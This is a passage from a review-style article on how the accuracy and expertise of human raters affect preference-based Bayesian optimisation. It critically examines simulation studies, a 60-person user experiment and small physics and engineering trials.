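| 0.2 | 94% | 92% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 85% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 87% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 75% | 31% | 2% |

At about 75% accuracy, the program largely stopped asking the rater and took measurements instead. The final result dipped at a noise level of 0.3 but recovered at higher levels. The program looks only one step ahead, and at 0.3 it kept requesting comparisons in the middle of the run because they still seemed worthwhile. At higher levels it stopped requesting them sooner. A fairly good rater can therefore lead to a worse result than a poor one, if the program can detect the poor rater's low accuracy.

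Measurements make this possible because they fix the size of the utility gaps, so the program can estimate the rater's noise separately. The program also spent more of its budget on comparisons when measurements were more expensive. The share was 3% when a measurement cost the same as a comparison and 41% when it cost twenty times as much. Lay raters who charge less than experts would get more questions for that reason alone.

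The rule for choosing questions made a very large difference. With an equally reliable simulated rater and comparisons alone on Hartmann, the rule that maximises the expected utility of the best option reached 21% of the best value, while the rule of Haltia and colleagues reached 87%. If an optimiser does badly with lay raters, the cause may be how it chooses its questions.

### Errors that repeat

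*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) contrasts random errors with the repeated errors of a misled expert. A program had to find the best of several actions and could first learn from the outcomes of an expert's actions. A "mistaken" expert sometimes took the best action and otherwise chose randomly among the rest. At worst, this expert was no help. An "adversarial" expert sometimes took the best action and otherwise took one that would have been best under different conditions. When this expert was seldom right, the program did worse than with no expert. Few novices are so thoroughly misled, and the program learned from outcomes rather than comparisons. However, a study that used comparisons found the same effect.

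Huang, Filstroff and colleagues, in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, gave each simulated expert a false picture of the function. The expert answers according to

g(x) = f(x) + δ(x),

where f is the true function and δ is a smooth random distortion drawn from a Gaussian process. An expert of this kind has no noise at all. The larger the distortion, the more answers are wrong, and the team adjusted its size to create five experts with accuracies from 50% to 90%.

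The program asked each expert to make 100 comparisons, choosing the most informative pairs, and then took 50 measurements of the true function. A neural network learned from both. The comparisons had the same weight as the measurements at first, but by the fiftieth measurement their share of the weight had fallen to about 7%. The team ran this 50 times on each of four functions, which had one, two, two and ten settings.

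The expert with 50% accuracy made the search worse than having no expert. Those with 60% or more did at least as well by the end as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which took the same 50 measurements without advice. Greater accuracy helped mainly by speeding up the early part of the run. Huang and colleagues gave a figure for the speedup only for the expert with 80% accuracy. This expert made the search between 1 and 25 times as fast, depending on the function, so even 80% accuracy did not guarantee a benefit.

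The 50% expert did harm because its answers described a smooth landscape that did not exist, which the program then had to unlearn. A coin would be right just as often, but its answers would contradict one another, and a model that allows for noise can learn to ignore them.

The program also sometimes did worse with only 10 comparisons than with none. Huang and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to so few answers. On some functions, 50 comparisons worked nearly as well as 100.

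The same team then replaced the simulated experts with the eight students described earlier, who saw the plot of each function for two minutes and then answered 25 questions. Their average accuracy was between 70% and 76.5% on the three functions, and their answers clearly sped up the search. Individual scores ranged from 52% to 88%. One student scored 52% on one function and 80% on another, although with 25 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by eight to ten points. The results suggest that real people can reach the simulated accuracies of 70% to 80%, at least when the task is to remember a shape.

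All of these experts had measurements to correct their errors. In the photo task from the opening section, the rater's answers are the only data, so no measurements can correct them. The finding that 60% accuracy is enough therefore applies to laboratories that can test candidates as they go, and is only weak evidence about PBO that relies on comparisons alone.

The distortions were also milder than many human biases. On the function with one setting, which runs from 0 to 1, the distortion at one point is almost unrelated to the distortion 0.2 away. The simulated expert therefore overrates some regions and underrates others, whereas someone who likes strong colours is biased in the same direction across the whole range.

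### Mistakes about where to look

Some methods ask the expert to narrow the search before it begins, which makes the expert's mistakes matter much more. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Hartmann function with 200 settings, only six of which had any effect. A simulated expert chose which settings the optimiser could vary. The strong expert had a 90% chance of including each setting that mattered and a 1% chance of including each one that did not. For the weak expert, the figures were 20% and 10%, so it chose on average about one useful setting and nineteen useless ones.

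The optimiser did nearly as well with the strong expert as if it had known the right six settings, but with the weak expert it did worse than a random search, with a regret of 3.20 on a function whose best value is about 3.32. When the weak expert could add settings at 16 points during the run, regret fell to 2.68. By the end, the expert would on average have added about 164 of the 200 settings, so much of the improvement probably came from undoing the original restriction.

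Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also tested bad advice about where to look, but their advice restricted only the comparison questions, not the later search. Their expert named a promising region, and the program drew its questions from there. In the worst case, the questions came from the region with the lowest total output. This hurt the results, but on most tasks the method still did better than an earlier human-guided optimiser and about as well as one that used no human advice. It may therefore be safer to have lay raters compare candidates than decide which candidates the optimiser can consider.

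The same detail weakens the result at 75% accuracy. All three raters in that test answered questions from a well-chosen region, so their knowledge of where to look was good even when their answers were poor. A lay rater might give poor answers and also not know where to look.

### Differences too small to notice

Near the end of a run the candidates are nearly equal, and a rater with an untrained eye or palate may see no difference between them. In the model of Erarslan and colleagues, such a rater answers "the same" whenever the perceived gap falls below a threshold, the just-noticeable difference γ. If A is better than B by Δ, the probability that the rater picks A is

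P(A over B) = Φ((Δ − γ) / (√2 σ)),

and the probability that they pick B has the same form, with −Δ in place of Δ. Whatever remains is the probability of "the same". If γ and σ are both 0.04, the rater calls two equally good candidates the same 52% of the time. Raising γ to 0.1 increases this to 92%.

This appears to limit how good the final result can be. If a rater cannot see differences smaller than γ and has to choose anyway, the answers close to the best candidate are random and give the optimiser no guidance. A less discerning rater should therefore leave it further from the best. Erarslan and colleagues tested this with functions rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows their program's average regret after 30 rounds, with the threshold in its model either fixed at zero or learned from the answers.

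| Function | Random pairs too close to tell apart (γ = 0.04 / 0.1) | Regret, threshold fixed at zero (0.04 / 0.1) | Regret, threshold learned (0.04 / 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% / 43% | 0.031 / 0.046 | 0.020 / 0.021 |
| Six-hump camel | 34% / 54% | 0.014 / 0.035 | 0.009 / 0.012 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% / 25% | 0.004 / 0.024 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Bukin | 10% / 25% | 0.155 / 0.266 | 0.115 / 0.184 |

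Without a learned threshold, weaker discrimination made the result worse on all four functions. The same happened to the older rule based on the expected utility of the best option, which received random picks whenever the rater saw no difference. Its regret on Branin rose from 0.034 to 0.044. But when the program learned the threshold, regret on the three smooth functions hardly changed and stayed far below 0.1, a difference too small for the rater to see.

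In the red coat example, where true utility is −(s − 0.5)², a program can locate the best saturation more precisely than the rater can. Suppose the rater notices no gap in utility smaller than 0.01. Every saturation from 0.4 to 0.6 then looks as good as the best one, but the rater still notices that settings outside this range are worse. A program that expects a smooth, fairly symmetrical function can therefore place the peak halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. The Bukin function has sharp ridges, so this reasoning works less well there, and regret rose even with a learned threshold.

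The threshold also has to influence which questions the program asks. When Erarslan and colleagues kept the learned threshold in the model but chose candidates by a standard rule that ignored it, regret on Branin was 0.047 instead of 0.020. Their own rule avoids pairs that the rater will probably call the same, as well as pairs with an obvious winner. But with γ at 0.4 on another function, 94% of the answers were "the same" and the method lost its advantage.

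Erarslan and colleagues also tested the effect of misjudging a rater's noise by running the program with σ at a quarter of its usual value and at four times its usual value. On Branin, regret was 0.022 and 0.019 respectively, compared with 0.020 at the usual setting, and none of the seven functions showed a significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, because theory suggests that overrating a rater's reliability is dangerous. A program that also learns a threshold can apparently make up for some of the error.

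If lay raters do worse than experts mainly because they miss fine differences, a "same" button and a suitable model could remove much of their disadvantage. This assumes that people press the button when they see no difference, but some may guess instead, or press it to finish sooner.

### How far simulated raters resemble people

A biased rater can be right on 82% of random pairs and still lead the optimiser to the wrong setting, as in the red coat example. Results for a simulated rater with 75% or 80% accuracy therefore apply to lay people only if they make the same kind of mistakes as the simulated rater.

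In most of these tests, the simulated errors also follow the formula the program assumes, or one close to it. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's mental picture may differ from the true function, and that their model treats any difference as noise. Their simulated rater has no false picture, so the tests cannot measure how much one would harm the optimiser's results. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues say that their synthetic comparisons provide a consistent test for optimisers and are not meant to reproduce the full richness of expert judgement.

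None of these studies simulated a panel of raters with a shared bias. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they used one expert at a time and drew the distortions at random, so the errors had no common direction from run to run. Their results cannot show whether ten lay raters would correct one another or repeat the same mistake.

The simulated raters don't get tired or change their standards. Huang and colleagues asked their students only 25 questions, a quarter as many as the simulated experts answered, partly to avoid boring the students. Erarslan and colleagues point out that their model has no term for the order in which a person tries two samples, or for an impression that carries over from one to the next. Both could matter when the samples are food.

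A better simulation would copy the pattern of mistakes in people's recorded answers. Erarslan and colleagues took a small step in this direction. They chose the threshold of 0.04 partly so that their simulated rater would answer "the same" about as often as three people operating a food extruder did.

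## A controlled experiment with 60 people and three tasks

Simulated raters answer every question and never decide that a result is good enough. In the experiment that included the photo task, 60 people with different amounts of experience used the same optimiser and could stop when they were satisfied. Ou and colleagues predicted that the more experienced people would get better results and like them more. The results were almost the same, and the more experienced people were less satisfied. Ou and colleagues concluded that novices "can achieve an expert level of quality performance".

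The finding about satisfaction is fairly well supported, but the conclusion about expert level is not, because the study had hardly any experts and its measures could barely distinguish good raters from bad ones.

### How the experiment worked

Ou and colleagues recruited 91 people from 13 countries through Prolific, an online panel, and kept 60. They dropped anyone who had a low approval rate on the panel, gave inconsistent personal details or spent three seconds or less on any round, which is too little time to read the screen. The remaining novices were probably more careful than an unfiltered online sample.

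Each person did one of three tasks, with 20 people per task, and repeated it with three different items. The tasks were improving the colour of photos, summarising news articles and simplifying 3D models. All three involve both correctness and taste, but they require different skills. Judging a summary takes good English, judging a photo takes some understanding of colour, and judging a 3D model takes technical training.

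In the text task, a small language model wrote the summaries. The optimiser adjusted four settings, two for length and two for randomness in word choice. People had to make the summary as short as possible while preserving the article's meaning. Because of this randomness, the same settings could produce different summaries, which added noise that raters could not control.

3D models in computer graphics consist of flat polygons, often thousands. Computers draw a model faster if it has fewer polygons, but removing too many spoils the shape. The optimiser controlled five settings, including how many polygons to remove and how strictly to preserve sharp edges. People could rotate and enlarge all four versions together.

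All three tasks used the photo interface and ran for up to twenty rounds, the first four of which were quasi-random. BoTorch's rule for maximising the expected utility of the best option was built for pairs, so Ou and colleagues adapted it to rankings. They fitted one Gaussian process to the rankings and a second to the utilities that the first estimated. They then used the second to choose the next four versions.

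The optimiser discarded ties and "I don't know" answers, according to *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment. One tie reduces the six pairs in a full ranking to five, and one "I don't know" reduces them to three.

The researchers measured every outcome in five ways. For summaries, they recorded the length and four standard scores based on the words and phrases shared with a reference text. For photos, they measured the change from the original in brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint. For 3D models, they measured the reduction in polygons, the regularity of the remaining ones and, in two ways, how much the model's appearance had changed. They also measured surface distance by sampling points on the original and simplified surfaces and finding how far each point was from the nearest one on the other surface.

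### What differed between the groups

The table compares the "experienced" group with the novices and leaves out the group in between. The percentages come from pairing every novice session with every experienced one, so 50% would mean no difference.

| Measure | Task | Experienced group compared with novices | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary length | Text | 0.20 words shorter (95% interval: 2.48 shorter to 2.08 longer) | .864 |
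| Change in brightness | Photo | 0.76 higher (10.38 lower to 11.89 higher) | .894 |
| Surface distance | 3D | 0.003 higher, as printed (0.0001 to 0.007 higher) | .046 |
| Labels given to the versions shown, on a scale from 0 to 1 | All | 0.02 lower (0.07 lower to 0.03 higher) | .489 |
| Utility learned by the optimiser | All | 0.03 higher (0.001 to 0.06 higher) | .042 |
| Number of rounds | Photo | More in 74% of pairings | .008 |
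| Number of ties | Photo | More in 73% of pairings | .015 |
| "I don't know" answers | 3D | Fewer in 66% of pairings | .023 |
| Satisfaction | All | Lower | .001 |

Surface distance was the only one of the 15 outcome measures on which the two groups differed significantly.

The evidence on satisfaction is the strongest. After each item, people answered four questions about the result, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. Experience level accounted for 23% of the variation in this score, with no sign that the effect differed between tasks. The researchers also correctly treated each person as one case in the test.

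Part of the gap may come from the questions, however. One of the four was whether the person could make a better version without the system. A skilled photo editor has good reason to say yes, even if their result with the system is as good as a novice's. The groups may also have differed in ways other than experience, since nobody can assign experience at random.

The figures on rounds and ties are weaker evidence because the researchers counted each person's three sessions as three different people. The test statistic is the number of novice-experienced pairs in which the novice had more rounds. With seven novices and six experienced people, it could be at most 42, but the published figure for the photo task is 99. If each person took the same number of rounds in every session, counting each person once would give a p value of about .18, which is not significant. The correct p value lies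 somewhere between that and the published .008.

The extra ties may be a result of the extra rounds, since a longer session offers more chances to call two photos equal. Ou and colleagues counted ties per session and took them as a sign that experienced people express their preferences more clearly. The ties could also have lengthened the sessions, because the optimiser discarded them and so got less information from each round.

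Novices gave more "I don't know" answers than experts in the 3D task, as one would expect of people judging technical quality without training. The p value is .023, but the 95% interval for the effect size includes zero, so the evidence is weak. If the difference is real, it is a practical drawback of using lay raters with this optimiser, because each such answer can deprive the optimiser of half the pairs in a round.

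In the text task, experienced people also took slightly longer over each round (p = .051) and moved the blocks more (p = .062). Ou and colleagues describe both differences as significant, although neither meets the usual threshold of .05. Novices took longer in the photo and 3D tasks. The researchers interpret experienced people's slower decisions as more thoughtful and their faster ones as more effective. If both slower and faster decisions count as signs of expertise, decision time can't provide much evidence about it.

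### Whether experienced raters were more consistent

Ou and colleagues also concluded that experienced people gave the optimiser more consistent and effective answers. They based this on the learned utility, which was 0.03 higher for the experienced group. The inference has some logic, because the model estimates a flat utility function when a person's answers contradict one another, so more consistent answers can produce higher peaks.

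But the average level of a learned utility is a poor measure of consistency. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change any comparison, so the average depends partly on how the program sets its scale. It also depends on which versions the program happened to show. A direct test would have been to show people some versions again and count how often they put them in the same order. The experiment didn't include such a test, and a difference of 0.03 with a p value of .042 is too small to make up for that.

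Neither group gave higher ratings than the other on the scale from "terrible" to "excellent". Across both groups, ratings rose by 0.002 per step, or about 0.04 over a whole session, which is roughly a sixth of the distance between two neighbouring labels. The best version may have improved more, because an optimiser also shows candidates whose ratings are still uncertain. Still, this is a small gain for a method meant to find what people like.

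### Satisficing and maximising

Ou and colleagues explain their results with an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. A person who satisfices accepts the first option that meets a set standard, while one who maximises keeps looking for the best. On this account, the novices were satisficing. They had few criteria, soon found a version that met them and were content with it, while the experienced people judged by more criteria, noticed more flaws and kept searching for something better.

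A person's standards can strongly affect how long a session lasts. Suppose the optimiser learns nothing and shows four random photos per round. Someone who accepts any photo in the top 10% has a 34% chance of seeing one in each round, and stops after about three rounds on average. Someone who accepts only the top 2% has an 8% chance per round and needs about thirteen rounds on average. The stricter person takes over four times as long, even though both are equally good at comparing photos.

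This person also ends up with a better photo, at least by their own criteria. If the experienced people were maximising and shared the researchers' criteria, their final results should have scored higher. Ou and colleagues suggest that the scores were no higher because the optimiser had already reached the limit of what it could produce.

They describe this limit in terms of Pareto optimality. A result is Pareto optimal if nothing can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. A summary, for example, is Pareto optimal if any further cut would lose some of the meaning. Once the optimiser reaches this point, an expert can still find faults, but no combination of settings can fix them all.

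A photographer might well want to brighten a face and leave the sky alone, but the five settings apply to the whole photo. Expert knowledge can't improve the result if the settings can't produce the difference the expert sees. The same photographer might be a great help to an optimiser with more settings.

The experiment doesn't show that this happened, because Ou and colleagues never calculated the limit. *The Decision Maker's Dilemma*, a set of slides from a talk (Ou, 2022), describes clusters of final 3D models as approximately Pareto optimal. But a Pareto optimal result can still be a bad compromise. For example, the original model with all its polygons is Pareto optimal, since no simplified version preserves the shape as well.

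Under this explanation, experienced people should also have gone on longer in every task, but they did so only with photos. In the other two tasks, the numbers of rounds were very similar (p = .953 for text and .751 for 3D), although satisfaction was lower there as well. Ou and colleagues did not ask people how they usually made decisions, so they inferred satisficing and maximising from the same behaviour that these ideas were supposed to explain.

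A simpler explanation for the experienced group's lower satisfaction is that people who know more about photos or 3D models may be harder to please, whatever search strategy they use. When choosing raters, it would therefore be a mistake to treat the novices' satisfaction as evidence of quality, or the experienced group's dissatisfaction as evidence that they used the optimiser poorly.

### Novices compared with whom?

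Showing that novices reached expert level requires experts to compare them with, but nobody in the photo or 3D task described themselves as an expert. In the 3D task, only four of the 20 people rated themselves above novice, fewer than the study placed in its "experienced" group. Twelve had no work experience in the field, and the other eight had less than a year.

Experience varied somewhat more in the photo task, where six people rated themselves above novice and two had worked with photos for more than five years. In the text task, participants rated their proficiency in English. Twelve of the 20 placed themselves at one of the two highest levels on the standard European scale, which is enough to follow a news story but doesn't imply editing skill.

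Machine learning researchers often use the word "expert" loosely. Díaz and Smith, in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications that mention experts or expertise and found that many never define the term. Ou and colleagues define their groups and acknowledge that the labels are relative, but they omit this qualification from their conclusion. In the slides for their conference talk, they note that they measured relative expertise, yet still write that novices can reach expert level. They also drew a diagram of outcome quality with separate places for "experienced" people, for experts and for a program that answers at random, although they had tested neither the experts nor the program.

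The instructions may have narrowed the gap further. Everyone doing the 3D task saw on-screen criteria for a good simplified model: few polygons, the important details and overall shape intact, and a wireframe that follows the curves of the surface. Knowing these criteria is part of a trained 3D artist's expertise. Telling lay raters what to look for may be an easy way to improve their answers, but the study can't show whether it worked, since nobody did the task without the instructions.

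### Measures that could hardly separate the groups

Finding no significant difference is informative only if the study could have detected a difference that matters. With seven people in one group, six in the other and one average score per person, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average experienced person would outdo about 95% of novices. A study would need about 70 people in each group to show that the groups are within half a standard deviation of each other.

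The intervals in the table show that the true difference in brightness could be as much as 11 units in either direction, so the data don't rule out a real effect. Summary length almost certainly differed by less than three words between the groups, in summaries of about 53 words. This is decent evidence that the groups produced summaries of similar length, but length doesn't indicate whether a summary is correct. In an example that Ou reproduces in the thesis, the language model wrote that Real Madrid had beaten Real 2–1. A score that counts shared words would drop very little because of this error, though a reader who follows football would reject the sentence at once.

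The photo measures have a different problem. They record how much a photo changed, but a large change can make it better or worse. A dark photo needs more brightness and an overexposed one needs less, so even a perfect editor would have no particular score on these measures.

They could, however, reveal a shared bias. If novices generally liked strong colours, as in the example of the red coat, their photos should have become more saturated than those of the experienced group. The study found no significant difference in saturation. This counts slightly against a strong bias of that kind, but a comparison of six or seven people per group could easily miss a moderate one, and the experienced group might have the same bias.

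Most of the measures didn't improve during the sessions either. None of the five text measures changed significantly. Two of the photo measures, contrast and temperature, did, but without a target we can't tell whether they improved. Ou and colleagues nevertheless write that both groups improved the objective measures. If answering more questions doesn't change a score, better answers may not change it either, so a novice and a professional could easily get the same score.

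Short sessions help explain the lack of progress. Judging from the published test statistics, a typical session lasted about seven rounds for text, nine for 3D models and ten for photos. The first four rounds were quasi-random, so in a typical text session the optimiser had only about three rounds, or twelve summaries, in which to use the person's answers.

The analysis appears to have stretched every session to 20 steps, whatever its real length, and then compared the groups over all the steps. This comparison included the quasi-random rounds, where the raters had no influence on which versions they saw. Including these rounds makes the groups look more alike. Comparing only the final results would have been a better test of whether expertise helps.

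The study also lacked a program that ranked the versions at random, which would have shown how much the outcomes depended on the answers. If the program had matched both groups, we could have learned nothing about either from the equal scores of novices and experienced people. In their simulations, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues included a rater who guessed for this purpose.

Ou and colleagues considered such a test but did not run it. They argue that a random rater can't serve as the bottom of a scale of expertise, because with infinitely many choices it would eventually produce a good result. This is true in theory, but people in the experiment saw at most 80 versions per session, and within that limit random answers are a good baseline. In the thesis, Ou later recommends simulated feedback as a reproducible baseline for judging whether human answers lead to better outcomes.

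Another useful check would have been to show the final results to other people without telling them who had produced each one. They could have judged whether a summary made sense or a photo looked natural, which the automatic scores measure poorly. The only human judgement of each result came from the person who had produced it, and it depended on that person's standards.

### The result on surface distance

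The one significant difference in outcome quality is hard to interpret. Ou and colleagues report that experienced people kept the surface distance lower, which would mean their simplified models were closer to the originals. But the printed coefficient is positive (0.003), which means a larger distance and so a worse result for the experienced group, unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis.

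The thesis plots surface distance as an ordinary distance, from about 0 to 0.02, with no sign of a reversed scale. So it is more likely that the experienced group did worse on this measure, or that the text contains an error. The public repository for *The Intelligence In the Loop* (Ou, 2022) has the data and scripts that could settle the question. Until somebody checks them, the result shouldn't count in favour of either group.

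The difference could also be due to chance. If the groups were identical and the 15 outcome measures were independent, there would still be a 54% chance of at least one measure differing at the .05 level. Some of the measures are closely related, which lowers this figure a little, but one result at .046 is still unsurprising.

Another reason for doubt is that participants could not perceive surface quality to any significant degree, as Ou notes in the 2022 slides. Ou and colleagues see the result as a sign that experienced people can detect technical differences that others miss. That is possible, but if hardly anyone could see surface quality, the difference more likely arose by accident or as a side effect of other choices.

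The thesis describes the same 60 people, and Ou and colleagues designed the group's study with 360 people to compare interfaces, so neither settles these questions with a new sample.

### Professionals and unstable preferences

An earlier study by the same group, *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022), did include professionals. Two full-time artists, one with more than three years in the industry and the other with more than eight, used a 3D simplification program in their daily work for three months. The team then tested the program in a laboratory with 20 people, 16 of whom had no industry experience in 3D modelling.

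The artists started 549 sessions, most of which ended after the first round without any optimisation. Of the 134 in which they asked for more versions, 16 (12%) ended with a satisfactory model, compared with 97 of 200 sessions (49%) in the laboratory. This fits the later finding that experience goes with lower satisfaction, and the artists' experience was real. But they were working on complicated models for customers, while the laboratory used simple ones such as a teapot and a cow, so the harder work could explain much of the difference.

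The artists may also have had higher standards. The models they rated good had lost about 80% of their polygons on average, compared with about 60% for those rated good in the laboratory. But the models were again different, and a very detailed industrial model can lose more polygons before anyone notices.

The artists rated inconsistently despite their experience. In one round, an artist rated two identical models of a head 4 and 1 out of 5. The artist explained in an interview that the ratings depended on models seen earlier, and admitted to a habit of calling one version in each round terrible. The same artist sometimes changed goals partway through, for example by deciding to accept more polygons for a better appearance. In another session, a wheel with a faulty back got the top rating because the program displayed it from the front.

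A single pair of ratings can't give an error rate, and nobody similarly asked the laboratory group to rate identical models. The examples do show that a professional can fail in several ways that are distinct in theory. Overlooking the back of a wheel is an ordinary mistake that a second look would correct. A change of goal replaces the utility function that the optimiser is learning, so the artist's old answers mislead it.

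Ou and colleagues believe that the program's output influences people's later judgements. Someone who has just seen a good model may rate the next one more harshly than they would have at the start, so ratings can stay flat even while the models get better. In the laboratory, 79 sessions were long enough to test for a trend, and the average rating rose significantly in only four.

Unstable preferences are probably only part of the reason. The program had nine settings, and the artists' sessions averaged about four rounds, enough for some sixteen versions. Even a perfectly consistent rater would struggle to guide a search through nine settings with so few answers.

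Rising standards could also explain the results of the experiment with 60 people. If experienced raters become stricter as they see better photos, they will take more rounds and end up less satisfied, just as maximisers would. The difference matters for an optimiser because a maximiser's utility function can stay fixed, while that of a rater with rising standards changes. To detect such changes, Ou suggests occasionally showing people earlier results again and checking whether they give the same answer.

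## Small trials in which physics or engineering supplies the right answer

A molecule on a metal surface has a most stable position, and a hole in a silicon wafer either meets its specification or doesn't. No computer can check in this way whether a photo has the correct brightness, which is one reason why the experiment with 60 people barely separated good results from bad ones. Trials with physics or engineering tasks have involved only a handful of people, but two of these trials found large differences between experts and less experienced people.

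### A molecule on copper

Camphor is a bulky molecule of 27 atoms, including one oxygen. It can settle on a flat copper surface in several positions, and the one with the lowest energy is the most stable. Mikkola and colleagues asked three people to find that position with their slider method. Three angles and three distances describe the molecule's position. For each question, the program fixed five of these six settings, and the person moved the sixth to where they thought the molecule would bind best. After 24 answers, the program worked out which position the person preferred overall.

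Two of the three people were materials scientists, one a PhD student and the other an experienced researcher, and the third was a non-expert. Each did the task twice, with slightly different rules for choosing the questions, and a program that answered at random did it four times. Mikkola and colleagues then used a quantum-mechanical simulation to calculate the energy of each preferred position. They also "relaxed" each structure, using the simulation to lower its energy by moving the atoms until they reached the nearest stable arrangement. The table gives the energies in electronvolts (eV), and lower numbers mean more stable structures.

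| Who answered | Energy as placed (eV) | Energy after relaxation (eV) | Steps needed to relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | −0.454, −0.371 | −1.023, −1.029 | 62, 39 |
| Expert 2 | −0.611, −0.564 | −1.007, −1.030 | 37, 45 |
| Non-expert | −0.481, −0.511 | −0.771, −0.762 | 32, 56 |
| Random program | −0.365, −0.612, +2.231, −0.216 | −0.643, −0.753, −0.959, −0.783 | 70, 63, 127, 88 |

Before relaxation, the experts did no better than the non-expert, and both averaged about −0.50 eV. All three people placed the molecule somewhat too high, apparently because height was hard to judge by eye. This weakened the binding in any orientation, which hid any difference in how well people had chosen the orientation.

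Relaxation removes most of the error in height. If the molecule starts near a stable position, relaxation hardly turns it, so the relaxed energy mainly shows which side of the molecule the person had pointed at the copper. *Detecting stable adsorbates of (1S)-camphor on Cu(111) with Bayesian optimization* (Järvi, Rinke and Todorović, 2020) independently lists the possible outcomes as eight stable structures, five with the oxygen atom closest to the copper and three with hydrogen closest. The best three oxygen structures relax to about −1.01 or −1.02 eV, and the hydrogen structures to between −0.66 and −0.78 eV.

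All four expert runs match the best oxygen structures, while both of the non-expert's runs match the hydrogen ones. The gap of about 0.25 eV is large enough that, in equilibrium at room temperature, a molecule would be roughly 17,000 times as likely to be in the lower-energy state, other things being equal.

The non-expert seems to have been careful. Their structures took an average of 44 steps to relax, compared with 46 for the experts' and 87 for the random program's. The non-expert had found a sensible but wrong resting position for the molecule, and reached almost the same energy both times. This looks more like a mistaken belief than noise, so more answers from the same person would probably not have corrected it.

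However, both experts knew the optimal structure before they started. The trial therefore shows that a person can pass knowledge to the optimiser through a slider, but not that experts can find a structure they don't already know. Järvi and colleagues warn that chemical intuition is difficult to apply to materials of this kind, and that someone with partial knowledge could easily mistake a fairly stable structure for the most stable one.

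There was also only one non-expert, who would have had a one-in-three chance of coming last of the three even if expertise made no difference. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to validate the result.

The random program makes the result harder to interpret. Two of its four runs ended with a lower energy than either of the non-expert's, and its average of −0.78 eV was slightly better than the non-expert's −0.77 eV. Its best run started at +2.231 eV, where the surface strongly repels the molecule, and took 127 steps to relax. The simulation's relaxation steps probably account for most of that run's success, so the relaxed energy can make a very bad answer look good. Still, by this measure the non-expert's answers were no better than random guesses.

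The trial's format also limits how far its results apply to ordinary PBO. In a pairwise question, the non-expert would see two orientations and might choose the right one more often than they could find it with a slider. But they would still need some reason to think that oxygen binds to copper.

### Engineers and algorithms with the same target

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of expertise. The team, from the chip-equipment company Lam Research, built a simulator of plasma etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes in a film of silicon dioxide. A player chose a recipe of 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows. The simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole, and the player kept trying recipes until all the measurements met the target.

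The players in this game chose the experiments, and the simulator measured the results. Nobody answered comparison questions, so the game shows how well experts search but gives no direct evidence about how well they rate candidates for an optimiser.

The players included six process engineers with PhDs. Three were seniors with more than seven years of experience, and three were juniors with less than one. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The seniors needed roughly half as much money as the juniors to make the same progress. With groups this small, the evidence is only suggestive, because even a result in which every senior beat every junior would occur by chance one time in twenty. The best senior met the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark for the algorithms.

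Kanarik and colleagues ran three Bayesian optimisers 100 times each, with no prior knowledge of the process. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the benchmark. The researchers let one run continue past the benchmark, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000. The costs favoured the engineers somewhat, because they usually tested four recipes per batch, at an average of $1,250 per recipe, while the algorithms tested one at a time for $2,000. The benchmark was also demanding, because it was the best of six human attempts.

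The researchers then had the winning engineer start the search and hand it over to an algorithm at one of five points, labelled A to E. The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting. After a handover at A, the earliest point, the algorithms beat the benchmark in only 20% to 43% of runs. The best results came at point C, where the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, including the engineer's experiments. Later handovers raised the total cost because the engineer's extra experiments cost money without clearly helping the algorithm.

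This engineer was very good at getting near the target but much worse at the final adjustments. All the engineers progressed quickly at first, then struggled to satisfy all six measurements at once. In 95% of their recipes, they changed only one or two settings. The algorithms changed many settings together, which may suit the last stage better because the settings interact strongly by then.

Much of the engineer's help probably came from narrowing the ranges. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target in the full space and a 0.27% chance within the engineer's ranges, about 90 times higher. The 0.003% figure is rough because it corresponds to about one success in 35,000 samples. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing within the engineer's ranges would reach the target within the benchmark cost 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best algorithm searching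 the full space without human help. The 13% estimate doesn't account for what the engineer spent on finding good ranges.

The engineer in the chip game knew where good recipes were likely to be, and that knowledge is most valuable before any data exist. Recipes were compared by measurement at every stage, so nobody had to judge small differences. The result therefore does not contradict the theory about noise, which suggests that experts should be most useful late in a run, when the candidates are nearly equal. In a PBO run without measurements, an expert might help both by setting the ranges at the start and by judging close comparisons at the end. No trial has tested this arrangement with lay raters in between.

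Experts don't always search better than algorithms, either. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021), expert chemists and engineers chose reactions in an online game linked to real laboratory experiments. On average, Bayesian optimisation needed fewer experiments than the experts did, and its results were more consistent. The chip engineers' early advantage may therefore depend on the process and on how much they knew about it.

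An optimiser can also limit the damage from a poor choice by drawing up the shortlist itself. Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, simulated people choosing experiments for a cell culture. Every option on the shortlist offered a reasonable trade-off between a high predicted yield and a chance to learn something. A simulated expert with perfect knowledge always took the option with the best true yield, and an adversary always took the worst. The adversary got poor yields, but after 30 rounds the optimiser's model had still identified untried recipes that looked very good. A lay person who chooses badly from such a shortlist might therefore waste experiments without ruining the model. The test used only five starting points for each simulated person and included no real people.

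### A robot operator who could not write down the goal

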